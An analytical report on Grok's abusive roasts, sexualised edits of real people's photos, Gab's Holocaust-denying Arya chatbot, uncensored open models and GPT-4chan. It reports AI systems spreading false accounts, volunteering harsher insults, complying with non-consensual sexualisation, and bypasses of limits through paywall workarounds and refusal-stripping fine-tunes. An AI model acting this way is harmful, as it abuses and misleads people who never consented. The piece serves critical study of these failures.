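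Grok's Hillsborough post is the least accurate of these because it repeated a discredited police account of the disaster. The disaster, at a stadium in Sheffield in 1989, led to the deaths of 97 Liverpool supporters. Police at first blamed the fans, and the victims' families spent decades getting that account overturned. In 2016, new inquests concluded that the victims had been unlawfully killed and that the supporters were not to blame.

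The user probably hoped for that. Liverpool fans did bear responsibility for the 1985 Heysel disaster in Brussels, and naming the two disasters together invites a writer to conflate them. But the request, as Vurley describes it, did not spell out the false claim, and an assistant that its maker sells as truth-seeking should not have supplied it. While the posts were spreading, Musk wrote on X that "Only Grok speaks the truth."

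Grok seems to have brought up the Munich air disaster without being asked about it. TechRadar describes a request for a vulgar attack on Manchester United and an answer about Munich, but the description is brief and may omit part of the wording. If it is complete, Grok took an instruction not to hold back as a request for the most hurtful thing anyone could say about the club, which was a reasonable reading.

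The posts most directly hurt bereaved families, survivors and, in the case of the religious posts, Muslims and Hindus who read them. Ian Byrne, the MP for Liverpool West Derby, called the comments "appalling and completely unacceptable". Liverpool and Manchester United asked X to remove posts, and the British government described them as "sickening and irresponsible". On the afternoon of Sunday 8 March, Vurley reported that X was investigating but that the posts were apparently still visible. xAI had issued no statement.

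X then deleted the posts that Sky News had reported to it. Elliott's *Elon Musk's Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend* noted that many others were deleted too, but that the company announced no change to its safeguards. Sky News saw some "vulgar" requests go unanswered and thought that X might have blocked certain terms. Such a block would be a weak fix, because it would not check what Grok writes and users could get round it by choosing another word.

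### Evidence to MPs, and the next day

Wifredo Fernández, who works on government affairs for X, was already due to appear by video before the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee on Monday 9 March. The session was about foreign disinformation and also had witnesses from TikTok and Meta. Asked whether X had a right-wing bias, Fernández called it a global town square and "sometimes the local pub, where a lot of banter and discussion happens". The committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026), shows that Grok came up late in the two hours.

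Edward Morello, a Liberal Democrat MP, raised the sexualised images that Grok had produced earlier in the year. Fernández agreed that they were unacceptable and said X had been working to put in place "the most robust guardrails available". Emily Thornberry, who chairs the committee, then brought up the Hillsborough posts. Fernández replied that there had been "some unacceptable generated responses", that X had "actioned those posts in accordance with our policies", which presumably meant deleting them, and that engineers were investigating to stop it happening again. Thornberry moved on to the National Security Act, and nobody asked how many posts there had been, which policy they broke or what the engineers expected to change.

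It happened again the following day, 10 March, when an X user asked Grok in German for a vulgar "roast", a mocking insult, of Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister. Reuters' *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post* (2026) reported that Grok used expletives about her and her work. It then offered, unprompted, to write something more extreme or to insult a different target.

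Her ministry called the post a "blatant denigration of a woman", according to *Musk loves Grok's "roasts." Swiss official sues in attempt to neuter them* (2026), a press article copied on the blog Worlab. She filed a criminal complaint for defamation and insult with the Bern public prosecutor on 20 March, The Next Web reported in *A former Swiss president just filed criminal charges over AI-generated abuse* (2026). The prosecutor's office has since opened an investigation, according to Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister's chatbot misogyny complaint*.

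Other people were targeted too. A Swiss article that the AI Incident Database reproduces in translation describes the roasts as the latest gimmick among X users, who were challenging Grok to insult people as crudely as it could. The engineers' investigation had evidently not stopped the roasts within a day. A day is very little time to retrain a model, but xAI could have imposed a temporary limit. In July 2025 it had changed Grok's system prompt overnight and switched off its text replies altogether.

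Fernández faced MPs again on 24 March, this time before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, whose *Oral evidence* (2026) records the exchange. Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, asked him about a different Grok answer, which explained step by step how a rejected partner would be likely to stalk a woman. He offered to take the matter back to his colleagues. Darlington told him that MPs did not want to keep asking about such things afterwards, and wanted to know what the company did at the design stage so that a chatbot could never give that answer. He agreed with her.

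Her complaint also applies to the roasts. X's main remedy in March was to delete posts after a journalist, a club or a politician had found them. Someone without a press office would have had to notice the abuse and report it alone.

### The argument from user choice

Grok's conduct has a serious defence, and parts of it are right. A user asked for each roast and decided whom to insult and how harshly, and a company that advertises an assistant as refusing less is keeping its word when the assistant complies. The user may also be the one legally responsible. World Radio Switzerland's *Karin Keller-Sutter looks to sue Grok* reports that there is no clear case law on who is liable for such a post, and that a professor at the University of St Gallen thinks the person who wrote the prompt is most likely to face prosecution. Even OpenAI lets users request abuse of an individual, within its other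 rules.

When users complained about the Hillsborough post in March, Grok replied that the post was not hate speech under UK law, because such speech must stir up hatred based on characteristics such as race and religion, and "Football club fans aren't protected."

The last point is correct, but hate speech law is not the only law that applies to football abuse. The Crown Prosecution Service, which brings criminal cases in England and Wales, has been pursuing fans who mock Hillsborough in chants. When a user mentioned this, Grok replied that its own post was an exaggerated response to a request for banter and that the context was different. That reply does not establish xAI's position, because a chatbot has no special knowledge of why it wrote something or what its developer intended. Its opinion on whether the post was legal also has no legal force.

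The argument also fails to cover the posts about religion, which is a protected characteristic. Even so, some of the posts about Islam and Hinduism may have been lawful in England. Under the Public Order Act 1986, stirring up religious hatred is an offence only when the words are threatening and the speaker intends that result, and the Act expressly does not prohibit ridiculing or insulting a religion. The threshold for racial hatred is lower, so the racist content that Sky News found is more likely to be unlawful.

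However, companies decide what their products will write, and most set limits much stricter than criminal law requires. xAI's 2023 announcement named hardly any limit except the law. Grok's reply about football fans follows naturally from that position, whether or not anyone at the company would have endorsed it.

The argument from choice is a good reason to let users decide what abuse they will put up with themselves, but it gives them no authority over what strangers must put up with. Someone who turns on Grok's unhinged voice consents to the abuse they receive. Stancil, Małgorzata Tusk and the Hillsborough families did not consent to the abuse written about them, and the users who requested it bore none of the consequences.

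Public replies make the abuse worse because they deliver it to its target. Stancil read posts about himself as users were requesting them. The treason post about Tusk reached a larger audience than most anonymous accounts could.

Grok wrote the abuse and posted it, and in the Swiss case it offered to write more. Defenders of user choice sometimes compare chatbots to word processors, whose makers nobody blames for abusive letters, but a word processor doesn't write or deliver the letter.

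Users also chose less of the content than the defence assumes. They picked the target and the tone, but Grok came up with the insults to Małgorzata Tusk, the stereotypes about Liverpool and possibly the Munich reference. Asking for "vulgar" banter about a rival club isn't necessarily asking for a lie about how 97 people died.

Blaming the user can also leave nobody to hold responsible. Keller-Sutter's complaint is against "persons unknown" because only the user's screen name was known, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Finance Minister Sues Over Grok's Sexist Outburst*. She therefore asked the prosecutor to consider whether X was responsible too. Reuters reported that she wanted prosecutors to examine whether those in charge at X had made Grok available knowing, or even intending, that people could use it to commit offences. That will be hard to prove, because a company can know that its product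 writes insults without intending any particular crime. After the weekend of 7 March, though, X had reason to expect that Grok would write such insults.

Stancil's experience is the strongest evidence against the defence. By his account, Grok refused such requests on 6 July and granted them on 8 July. What users wanted had not changed, so it cannot explain the difference. xAI had changed the assistant, accidentally by its own account, and that change determined whether Grok publicly posted what users asked for.

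He was already getting hundreds of replies from neo-Nazis before Grok began replying, and a stricter chatbot would not have made those people go away. Grok added speed and, by his description, encouragement, because every answer showed people they could go further. It is hard to tell from one man's account of one day how much worse this made things.

### Where insult is legitimate

Plenty of insults deserve protection. Comedians roast guests who have agreed to it, friends abuse each other fondly, and people have always been rude about their rulers. Tusk, Erdoğan and Keller-Sutter are among the most powerful people in their countries. An assistant that refused every crude joke about a head of government would be siding with the powerful, and Turkey's law against insulting the president is an example of a state enforcing that kind of refusal. Retelling a politician's life as a gangster film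 is a familiar kind of comedy. So is football abuse, which fans on both sides expect and mostly enjoy, and Fernández's comparison of X to a pub is fair to that extent.

Online culture does not always separate edgy humour from abuse, as TechRadar remarked, but the facts of these cases usually make the difference clear. A roast guest has agreed to take part, and a politician has at least accepted public criticism of how they govern. Satire of Tusk's dealings with Germany, however unfair, falls within that criticism. Sexually abusive remarks about his wife and insults about Erdoğan's dead mother do not, since neither woman governed anyone. Satire also exaggerates things that its audience already knows to be true or recognises as absurd, whereas a reader who knew little about Hillsborough could have come away believing that the fans were to blame. Instructions for breaking into Stancil's house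 do not belong to any form of comedy.

Keller-Sutter's case is the hardest to classify because she is a serving minister and Grok wrote the roast at a user's request. Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister files digital abuse complaint against AI chatbot Grok* presents her complaint as a break with the American understanding of free speech, under which much of the post would probably be legal. But her ministry objected to the misogyny, which OpenAI's hard rule on hateful content would probably exclude even when a user asks for it. She would have had little to complain about if Grok had written a rude joke about her budget at the user's request.

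## Sexualised images of real people, December 2025 onwards

Two months before the posts about football disasters, X users were using Grok to sexualise photographs of strangers. A user would reply to someone else's picture and ask Grok to change the person's clothing or pose. Grok then posted an altered version in the same thread, typically showing the person in a bikini, underwear or transparent clothes. Most of the people in these images were women, and some were children.

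The requests went to the ordinary @grok account, so users did not have to switch on Spicy mode. Paying subscribers had been able to ask the account for edits since December 2024, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, and X gave the feature to all its users a year later.

xAI had warning of the abuse. Users were requesting such edits by May 2025, and that August fifteen groups asked the authorities to investigate Grok Imagine. Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), from the group that led them, recalls that Imagine then put some obstacles in the way of using real photographs. On X the photograph was already in the thread.

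### Whose pictures, and who asked

Bouchaud (2026) gives the best description of the requests in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. He collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, nearly all to someone else's post. These shares cover every kind of request, including plain questions, but at least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. Judging by profile pictures and first names, about 83% of the people asking for images were male. Fewer than a third of the accounts had either clue, and Bouchaud accepts that both are crude.

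Few of the people in the images were famous. Bouchaud's software recognised a public figure in 6% of a separate collection of 20,000 images, and he concluded that most of the rest probably showed regular users or minor influencers. According to KQED, a plaintiff in California discovered a day later that Grok had altered and published her photograph, and she reported it to X to have it taken down.

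Bouchaud describes teenagers who asked Grok for a harmless costume edit of themselves. Other users then demanded versions that were sexualised, mocked disabled people or added Nazi uniforms, and Grok complied in the examples he gives. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok also sexualised a picture of the body of a woman whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis that week.

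Grok usually refused to produce nudity but agreed to put people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The limit therefore depended on how much of the body an image showed, regardless of whether the person had consented.

### How many images

Two larger counts put the number of sexualised images in the millions. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) took the totals for their New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, extrapolated from a random sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives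 the Center's figures.

| Who counted | Period | Images examined | Sexualised images | Images of minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000, collected without filtering by content | 53% showed people in minimal clothing | 30 in minimal clothing, found by hand |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 of 4.4 million | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, all of women | No separate count |
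| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million | 65%, or about 3 million, of men, women and children | 101 in the sample, or about 23,000 in total |

Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, so output rose about fourteenfold. Conger and colleagues link the jump to Musk, who that day shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body. His posts probably contributed, but X had also opened the feature to everyone that month, and requests had been increasing throughout December.

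The gap between 41% and 65% comes mostly from different definitions. The Center counted men and children as well as women, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out that it did not assess whether the people had consented. Musk's own bikini picture would therefore count. The total is also a count of images rather than victims, since users could request many versions of one photograph.

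The figure for children is much less certain. It rests on 101 images, and chance alone in a sample that size would allow a total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Software or a reviewer also has to guess age from a face, which adds more uncertainty. If the rate at which Bouchaud found his 30 images had held over the Center's period, the total would be about 7,000. He counted an earlier and mostly quieter week, and checked by hand only the images in which software had already detected a young person. The software put 2% of all his images in that group, but the 2% includes people who looked 18 and children in ordinary clothes, so it is not an estimate of sexualised images of minors.

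Sources disagree on the period covered by a widely repeated figure of 6,700 sexually suggestive images. Indicator, which attributes the figure to the researcher Genevieve Oh, gives it as the number over 24 hours, whereas the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) gives it as the number per hour. The Times's total works out at about 8,300 an hour, so the hourly version is almost certainly right.

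The broad result doesn't depend on trusting the Center, because the Times reached a figure of the same order of magnitude with a different method and a sample 26 times larger. Readers may suspect the Center of hostility to Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January.

### What X and xAI changed

The Grok account apologised on 28 December for sexualised images of two girls, according to a timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Sexualised images continued to appear after that. Like Grok's earlier statements about itself, the apology is not evidence of what staff had done.

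Musk first responded by warning users, writing on 3 January that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it. The warning did not change Grok's behaviour or address images that were degrading but legal, which in many countries included fake bikini pictures of adults.

On 8 or 9 January, depending on the source, X limited image requests to paying subscribers. Other users got a link inviting them to subscribe. The number of images fell sharply. But *Grok'd*, by the investigative group CIR, recounts that CIR analysts found two ways round the new limits in 15 minutes on 9 January. Grok's own website still made such images without a login or payment.

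X went further on 14 January, after Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok and after Ofcom, the British media regulator, had opened an inquiry. X stopped all users worldwide, including subscribers, from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing. It blocked the generation of such images only in places where they are illegal, and did not list the places.

Blocking by location is a poor way to protect the person pictured, because the block presumably depends on where the user is. Someone in a country where such images are legal could still make one of a woman who lives where they are illegal, and the image could then reach her. The approach follows from xAI's 2023 promise to empower users "subject to the law", because if the law is the only limit, the limit varies by country.

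By 19 March xAI had also put Grok Imagine behind a subscription, both in the app and on the website.

### Whether the limits held

The restrictions mostly worked on X. About half the images in AI Forensics' first sample showed people in minimal clothing, but by 13 and 14 January the share had fallen below 10%, before or just as X made its announcement. A paywall alone should reduce the number of images more than the proportion that are sexual, unless paying users want different things, so xAI had probably tightened Grok's behaviour before announcing the change.

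Conger and colleagues found, however, that after the new rule took effect, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A rule about clothing encourages users to look for garments it doesn't cover. Requiring consent would have covered every garment, but it would be harder to enforce because the software can't tell from a photograph what the person in it has agreed to.

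Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed, told it that the people pictured had not consented, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Reuters published the results in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gave more detail.

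| | 14 to 16 January | 27 to 28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 55 | 43 |
| Requests that Grok met | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters also told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they said they would use the images to degrade the person. Grok described a request as inappropriate only seven times. The other failed requests produced errors, no response or pictures of someone else. xAI did not say whether it had changed anything between the two rounds, and with so few requests the drop from 82% to 67% could be chance.

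The test is small, and the reporters chose the requests to probe a weakness, so the percentages do not measure what ordinary users received. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. Grok usually complied even when told that the subject objected, while OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time. Developers therefore knew how to make a model refuse such requests.

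The January changes mainly removed the images from public view, which was a real gain, but did not stop Grok from making them. On 20 January, AI Forensics could still generate sexualised pictures of individuals. It had also examined about two thousand users' private conversations with Grok, and most contained nudity or sexual activity. Some appeared to show minors, and AI Forensics passed those to French regulators. AI Forensics doesn't explain how it chose the conversations, so they show what Grok would produce but little about how often.

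### An insult nobody has to believe

The altered images on X deceived hardly anyone, although deepfakes are often discussed as a form of deception. The Grok account posted them, usually directly below the original photograph and the request. The women pictured still objected. On 5 January, one told Grok to delete a picture of her and wrote, "I didn't give you my permission".

Her complaint was about control, because a stranger had used her face and body for his own amusement in front of her followers and had shown that anyone else could do the same. AI Forensics similarly describes the harm as real even if the image is fake. It argues that a rule limited to sexually explicit material is too narrow, and gives the example of an image edited to remove a Muslim woman's hijab.

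The company has taken the opposite position in court. Jess Asato, a British MP, is suing over sexualised images of her, and the company argues that obviously fictitious AI-generated content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*. The argument has some logic, because privacy law largely protects true information and an invented picture discloses none. Even if a court accepts it, it answers only the privacy claim, since an image can harass and humiliate someone without revealing anything private.

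Stancil's case had already shown that text can frighten someone without persuading anybody. A correction can undo some of the harm of a false statement like the Hillsborough reply, but with the images there is nothing to correct. Viewers already knew the pictures were AI-generated, so the machine-readable mark that European rules require would have given them no new information. The harm can grow later if someone copies a picture out of the thread and shows it to people who may believe it is real because they have not seen the original.

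In 2023 Musk defended Grok by saying that it supplies only what people can already find on the internet. That defence also does not cover these images, which did not exist until Grok made them.

### The paywall

AI Forensics found that accounts with X's paid verification badge made 22% of the images before the January limit and virtually all of them afterwards. It concluded that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". Virginia and Oregon made a similar argument in November 2026, when they became the first American states to sue over the images. Virginia claims that the paywall did not stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable", according to an Associated Press report reproduced in HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*.

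The paywall quickly cut the number of images, and someone who has paid by card is easier to identify than someone with a free account. But it did not protect the people in the photographs from anyone willing to pay, and for about six days, until X blocked the edits, it gave users who wanted to undress a stranger in a photograph a reason to subscribe. The public evidence does not establish that this was profitable. AI Forensics measured who made the images, but no published figure shows how many people subscribed to make them, or whether the fees covered the cost of producing them.

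In January, a bipartisan group of 35 state attorneys general had already told xAI to adopt limits that went beyond a paywall, according to Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content*. They also wanted X to let people stop the @grok account from editing their pictures or replying to their posts. This would give the person pictured control over edits, which X had first let anyone request and later only paying users.

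### The company's answer

xAI answered questions from Reuters in January with the message "Legacy Media Lies". Musk said on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. The counts from X don't contradict him, because they mostly concern children in swimwear or transparent clothes, but the material AI Forensics sent to French regulators might.

The company gave its fullest reply on 23 November 2026, the day the two states announced their lawsuits. In a statement quoted in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), it called sexual content involving minors abhorrent and said that explicit images of real people made without consent had no place on X or in Grok. It blamed people who had broken its terms of service and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and said it had acted promptly to tighten those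 safeguards. It also said that automated checks screen every request and finished image, according to *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes* (Gantert, 2026).

Some users evaded the limits, and Virginia alleges that people openly traded methods for doing so and that the company was slow to respond. But AI Forensics found that the requests in its December sample were simple and direct, and the Reuters reporters told Grok that they had no permission. If the automated checks were already running in January, they let through most of what the reporters asked for.

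Virginia also blames Grok's published system prompt, which it says told the model to "assume good intent" and not to infer from certain words that a person was a minor. This instruction has a reasonable purpose when the characters are fictional adults, since many harmless requests look suspicious. When it is applied to photographs of real people, the user gets the benefit of the doubt and any mistake harms the person pictured.

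The word "promptly" is hard to accept. In July 2025, xAI switched off Grok's text replies on the day it noticed the antisemitic posts. This time, Grok kept making images for eleven days after its own apology before X imposed the first limit, and it posted more than four million of them in the last nine of those days.

The company is suing at least two people in the United States whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, and has called for the prosecution of anyone who tries to do so. But lawsuits against individuals are slow. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample alone came from about 8,500 accounts, and even if only half of those accounts had asked for something sexual, courts could not deal with them one by one.

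## Gab's chatbots and openly released uncensored models

xAI has blamed Grok's worst episodes on unauthorized edits, outdated instructions and users who broke its terms of service. Andrew Torba, the founder of the far-right social network Gab, makes no such excuses, because he sells his chatbot on its lack of filtering. After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, he told Gab's users in a promotional email that they had seen a "brief glimpse of an uncensored Grok". His own assistant, Arya, worked that way "not as a temporary bug, but as a foundational feature". Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Gab AI*, an analysis by an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reproduces the email.

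### From Gabby to Arya

Torba founded Gab in 2016 for people who objected to the rules of larger social networks. In 2018 a man posted on Gab that he was about to act, then attacked a synagogue in Pittsburgh. Several payment and hosting companies stopped serving the site afterward. Gab's guidelines prohibit threats of violence, but antisemitism is common on the site.

Torba became interested in AI soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In January 2023 he wrote that mainstream AI was biased and that unrestricted AI would speak "taboo truths", according to GNET (2024), a research network that studies how extremists use technology. GNET found the same complaint among other far-right users, who also shared antisemitic conspiracy theories and advice on bypassing mainstream assistants' limits.

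When Gab announced its first chatbot, Gabby, it also promised an alternative to ChatGPT, and Torba described AI as part of a spiritual battle, the Daily Dot reported. That alternative, Gab AI, opened in early 2024 with more than 100 characters, including one that imitated Hitler. Torba said it would counter the "liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview" of other assistants, according to the Antisemitism Research Center's *MechaHitler and the New Age of Digital Antisemitism*. The Talmud is a central text of Judaism, so his complaint was partly about Jews.

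Some of Gab's own users wanted firmer limits. The Daily Dot found that after the World Jewish Congress published a report on Gab and its chatbots, one user told Torba he was praying for him, but others accused Torba of doing nothing while people on the site made death threats and taught one another to build bombs.

### An assistant with fixed opinions

WIRED and other outlets reported in 2024 that Gab had instructed its chatbots to deny the Holocaust. Such an instruction does not make an assistant less filtered, because a user who only wants to know how many people died gets a false answer and has less choice than with an ordinary assistant. The answer is hostile output that the user did not request and the company intended.

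It is less clear how much Gab did beyond writing instructions. The Antisemitism Research Center, part of an advocacy movement, states that Gab trained its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate writes that Gab trained the model on posts from its own network, but also that no public information exists about the model's training. The statement that no public information exists is safer to rely on. Researchers had reproduced Grok's "white genocide" replies with an inserted instruction alone, so Gab would not have needed to train a model on Holocaust denial to make it produce such denial.

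Torba also advertises Arya's politics, claiming that it is the only model to score consistently in the "right-wing quadrant" of the political compass. Grok had embarrassed Musk in 2023 by scoring on the left of the same test. Gab's promotional page also used the Washington Post's test for political bias, according to *A.I. Hall of Horrors*, a sympathetic blog post by deepd1ve that compares Arya's answers with those of larger companies' assistants. In the example the post quotes, Arya defends the Electoral College, the American system for choosing presidents, saying that it protects smaller communities.

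The complaint that ChatGPT leans left is an ordinary conservative argument, and an assistant could make it while describing the Holocaust accurately. Gab combines it with Holocaust denial, which a customer with a reasonable complaint to investigate may not expect from a product that claims to fix the problem.

### Arya on X

Gab AI joined X in January 2024, but users could not get answers by tagging it until 12 July 2025. That was four days after Grok's Hitler posts and the day most people read xAI's apology for them. Torba had called Grok's antisemitic statements "glorious" and "true", and antisemitic influencers were recommending Gab AI as the uncensored alternative to Grok.

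Blue Square Alliance Against Hate counted more than 92,000 posts that tagged the account in its first few weeks and more than 56,000 replies. The replies included claims that the Holocaust's death toll was false, that the Hamas massacre of 7 October 2023 was a "false flag", and that Jews control the media and finance. The group also points out that "Israel", "Epstein" and "Jewish" were among the bot's most frequent words. These word frequencies are weaker evidence, because users looking for conspiracy theories would have asked about those subjects whatever the bot's own bias.

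Gab's account encouraged those questions by inviting people to name a favourite conspiracy theory or a piece of history they thought untrue. Many of the replies count as requested hostility in a narrow sense, because a user asked a loaded question and got a hateful answer. But Gab had invited the question and chosen the answer in advance.

The replies reached far fewer people than Grok's. The group estimates that they drew nine million views in total, or about 160 each, while Grok's post calling Donald Tusk a traitor had more than 880,000 before its deletion. Users had tagged Grok in over 44 million posts since March 2025, roughly a hundred times as often as they tagged Gab AI, allowing for the longer period. The group's figure of 45 trillion views for posts mentioning Grok cannot be right, because it would mean about a million views per post, so its counts of tags are more believable than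 its counts of views.

Users sometimes set Grok and Gab AI against each other, and one had them argue over the blood libel, the medieval lie that Jews murder Christian children. In another exchange, Gab AI described a bank nationalization in Germany in 1933, and Grok called the description inaccurate and antisemitic. X then banned the Gab AI account, according to Fandom Pulse's *X Bans Gab AI After It Gives Information On Bank Nationalization*. Fandom Pulse is a partisan blog that took Gab's side, so it had no reason to flatter Grok. Its report suggests that xAI's repairs had worked, at least on that subject.

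The blog's only source for X's reason for the ban is Grok, which cited hateful conduct and misinformation. Torba said only that he had contacted X's support team. If X banned the account for hateful conduct, it penalized a competitor's chatbot more harshly than its own, since Grok had returned within days of praising Hitler. The difference is defensible if X thought that xAI had fixed Grok and that Gab did not intend to fix Arya.

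Torba directed users to Gab's website and asked them to support the company by buying a Gab AI Plus subscription. Gab was still in business in 2026, with Arya among its products.

### Models without refusals

Gab decides what Arya says, whereas other products labeled "uncensored" leave that to the user. Some are commercial services, such as Venice. Others are open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can download and run. Further training can remove such a model's refusals, and people share the altered versions.

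Once a model is downloaded, its developer no longer controls most of the layers that limit an assistant. Whoever runs the copy writes the system prompt, chooses the text the model reads and decides whether to add an output filter. The developer's only remaining influence is the training, which other people can also change, so the developer cannot enforce any minimum limits on content. A company that runs an uncensored model for customers can still filter requests and answers. It sets its own minimum limits, and a buyer can learn little about them from the word "uncensored".

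Rinaldo Nazzaro, the founder of the neo-Nazi group The Base, recommended one of these models to his followers in case they needed information from "totally uncensored AI", according to 404 Media's *Founder of Neo-Nazi Group the Base Instructs Followers to Use 'Uncensored' AI*. He did not specify what kind of information. 404 Media also reports that another model from the same company had produced instructions for killing someone and for ethnic cleansing. Nazzaro's post shows that he valued an assistant that would not refuse, but not that his followers used it or that it provided anything they could not have found elsewhere.

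Most of the known uses are less organised. GNET (2023) found that by mid-2023, users of 4chan, an anonymous forum with a large far-right following, had built customised chatbots for violent sexual stories, some of which involved neo-Nazis. It raised the concern that such chatbots would make it easier for extremists to justify real violence. The concern is reasonable, but GNET gave only examples of the output and did not measure its effect on readers.

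Euronews' *Uncensored AI* (June 2026) reported that conservative influencers were spreading conspiracy theories about Europe and citing a chatbot of that name as a source. Saying that an uncensored AI confirmed a claim implies that other assistants are hiding it. Torba also sees chatbots as persuasive, writing after the Grok episode that the "vast majority of people" believe whatever an AI model tells them.

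Betley and colleagues' test of an overly obedient GPT-4o suggested that removing a model's refusals does not by itself make it hostile. An uncensored open model probably behaves similarly, giving a recipe when asked for one and producing abuse only when someone requests it. A model trained on abusive text may produce abuse without being asked.

### GPT-4chan

In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model about as capable as OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models, on millions of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, known as /pol/. The resulting model, GPT-4chan, wrote like the board's regulars, who are often racist, sexist and homophobic.

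Kilcher then let a bot post the model's output on /pol/ for days without telling users there that it was a machine, which he described as an experiment. Most users did not realise they were talking to a bot, and some agreed with it or praised its humour. Grok's replies appear under its name, so readers know that software wrote them, whereas readers on /pol/ could have taken the model's posts as evidence that more people shared those views.

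Kilcher also claimed in a video that training on 4chan "measurably leads to a more truthful model" (Fortune, 2022), and companies selling permissive assistants would later make similar claims. GPT-4chan had beaten GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Kilcher admitted that the test might be at fault, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, also thought the result showed the limits of existing tests. A model that has learned to respond dismissively to everything may avoid some popular errors without having more knowledge than its predecessor.

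Kilcher had put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to use. The site first restricted access and then disabled it, and Delangue intervened in person. Disabling access did not remove the copies people had already downloaded. More than 300 technology experts signed a petition condemning what Kilcher had done.

### Where the hostility comes from

| Product | Source of the hostility | How the maker described it | What the maker can do about it |
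|---|---|---|---|
| Gab's Arya | The company's instructions, and perhaps its training | A "foundational feature" | Change it at any time |
| Uncensored open models | Mostly the user's requests | A lack of censorship | Little, once people have copies |
| GPT-4chan | Training on abusive posts | An experiment | Stop distributing it |
| Grok, July 2025 | Probably old instructions, combined with hostile threads | An error | Change it at any time, as xAI did |

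Torba's use of the word "bug" assumes that xAI never wanted Grok to praise Hitler, as the company maintains. That is plausible, but the two companies differed less in their methods than in their intentions, since both had tried to move an assistant to the right through its instructions. Gab specified the false conclusion it wanted, while xAI asked for bluntness and distrust of the media and then had to disown the conclusions Grok reached.

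The abuse that users request from Grok is more like the output of uncensored models, since the user picks the target. But Grok publishes the result, whereas someone who runs a model at home and asks it to insult a neighbour must still decide to send it. An open model makes more dangerous material available, because nobody can correct the model or switch it off.

### A small business

Gab AI's *Form C-AR* (2026), the annual report that American companies file after raising money by crowdfunding, gives revenue of $1.73 million for 2025, down 10% from the year before. The company lost $73,000, had five employees and saw its cash fall by half to $140,000. Although it is called Gab AI, a name it took in 2016, long before it had a chatbot, these figures cover the whole business, including the social network, so Arya's share of the revenue must be smaller.

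Gab's revenue shrank in 2025, even though Grok brought Arya more publicity that year than Gab could have bought. Torba claimed that the chatbot was becoming more popular, but any extra subscriptions were not enough to stop the decline. X could earn as much as Gab did that year from about 9,000 subscribers paying Premium+'s original price of $16 a month.

His figures need checking. Dougherty and Hayden (2019) reported for the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks hate groups, that a person working for Gab's web host doubted the number of users the company had claimed in official filings. The 2025 accounts also come from Gab, but they show a fall in revenue, which a company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to invent.

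Gab's size is an imperfect measure of demand for less filtered assistants. Payment companies have refused to deal with it, its name puts off customers who might like a blunt assistant, and its staff of five cannot build a model that competes with those of the largest laboratories. The company may have recognised this. AIcovery's *Gab AI*, an entry in a directory of AI tools, describes a single subscription that also includes ChatGPT's underlying model, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Directory entries are unreliable, but if this one is correct, Gab's paying customers also wanted the assistants that Torba calls satanic.

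Demand for uncensored open models is harder to judge because people who run them privately leave no subscriptions or public posts to count. The models are free, and a user with some technical skill can run one that refuses almost nothing. Many people may want that for fiction, security research or privacy, so even an accurate count of users would not show how many want it for abuse.

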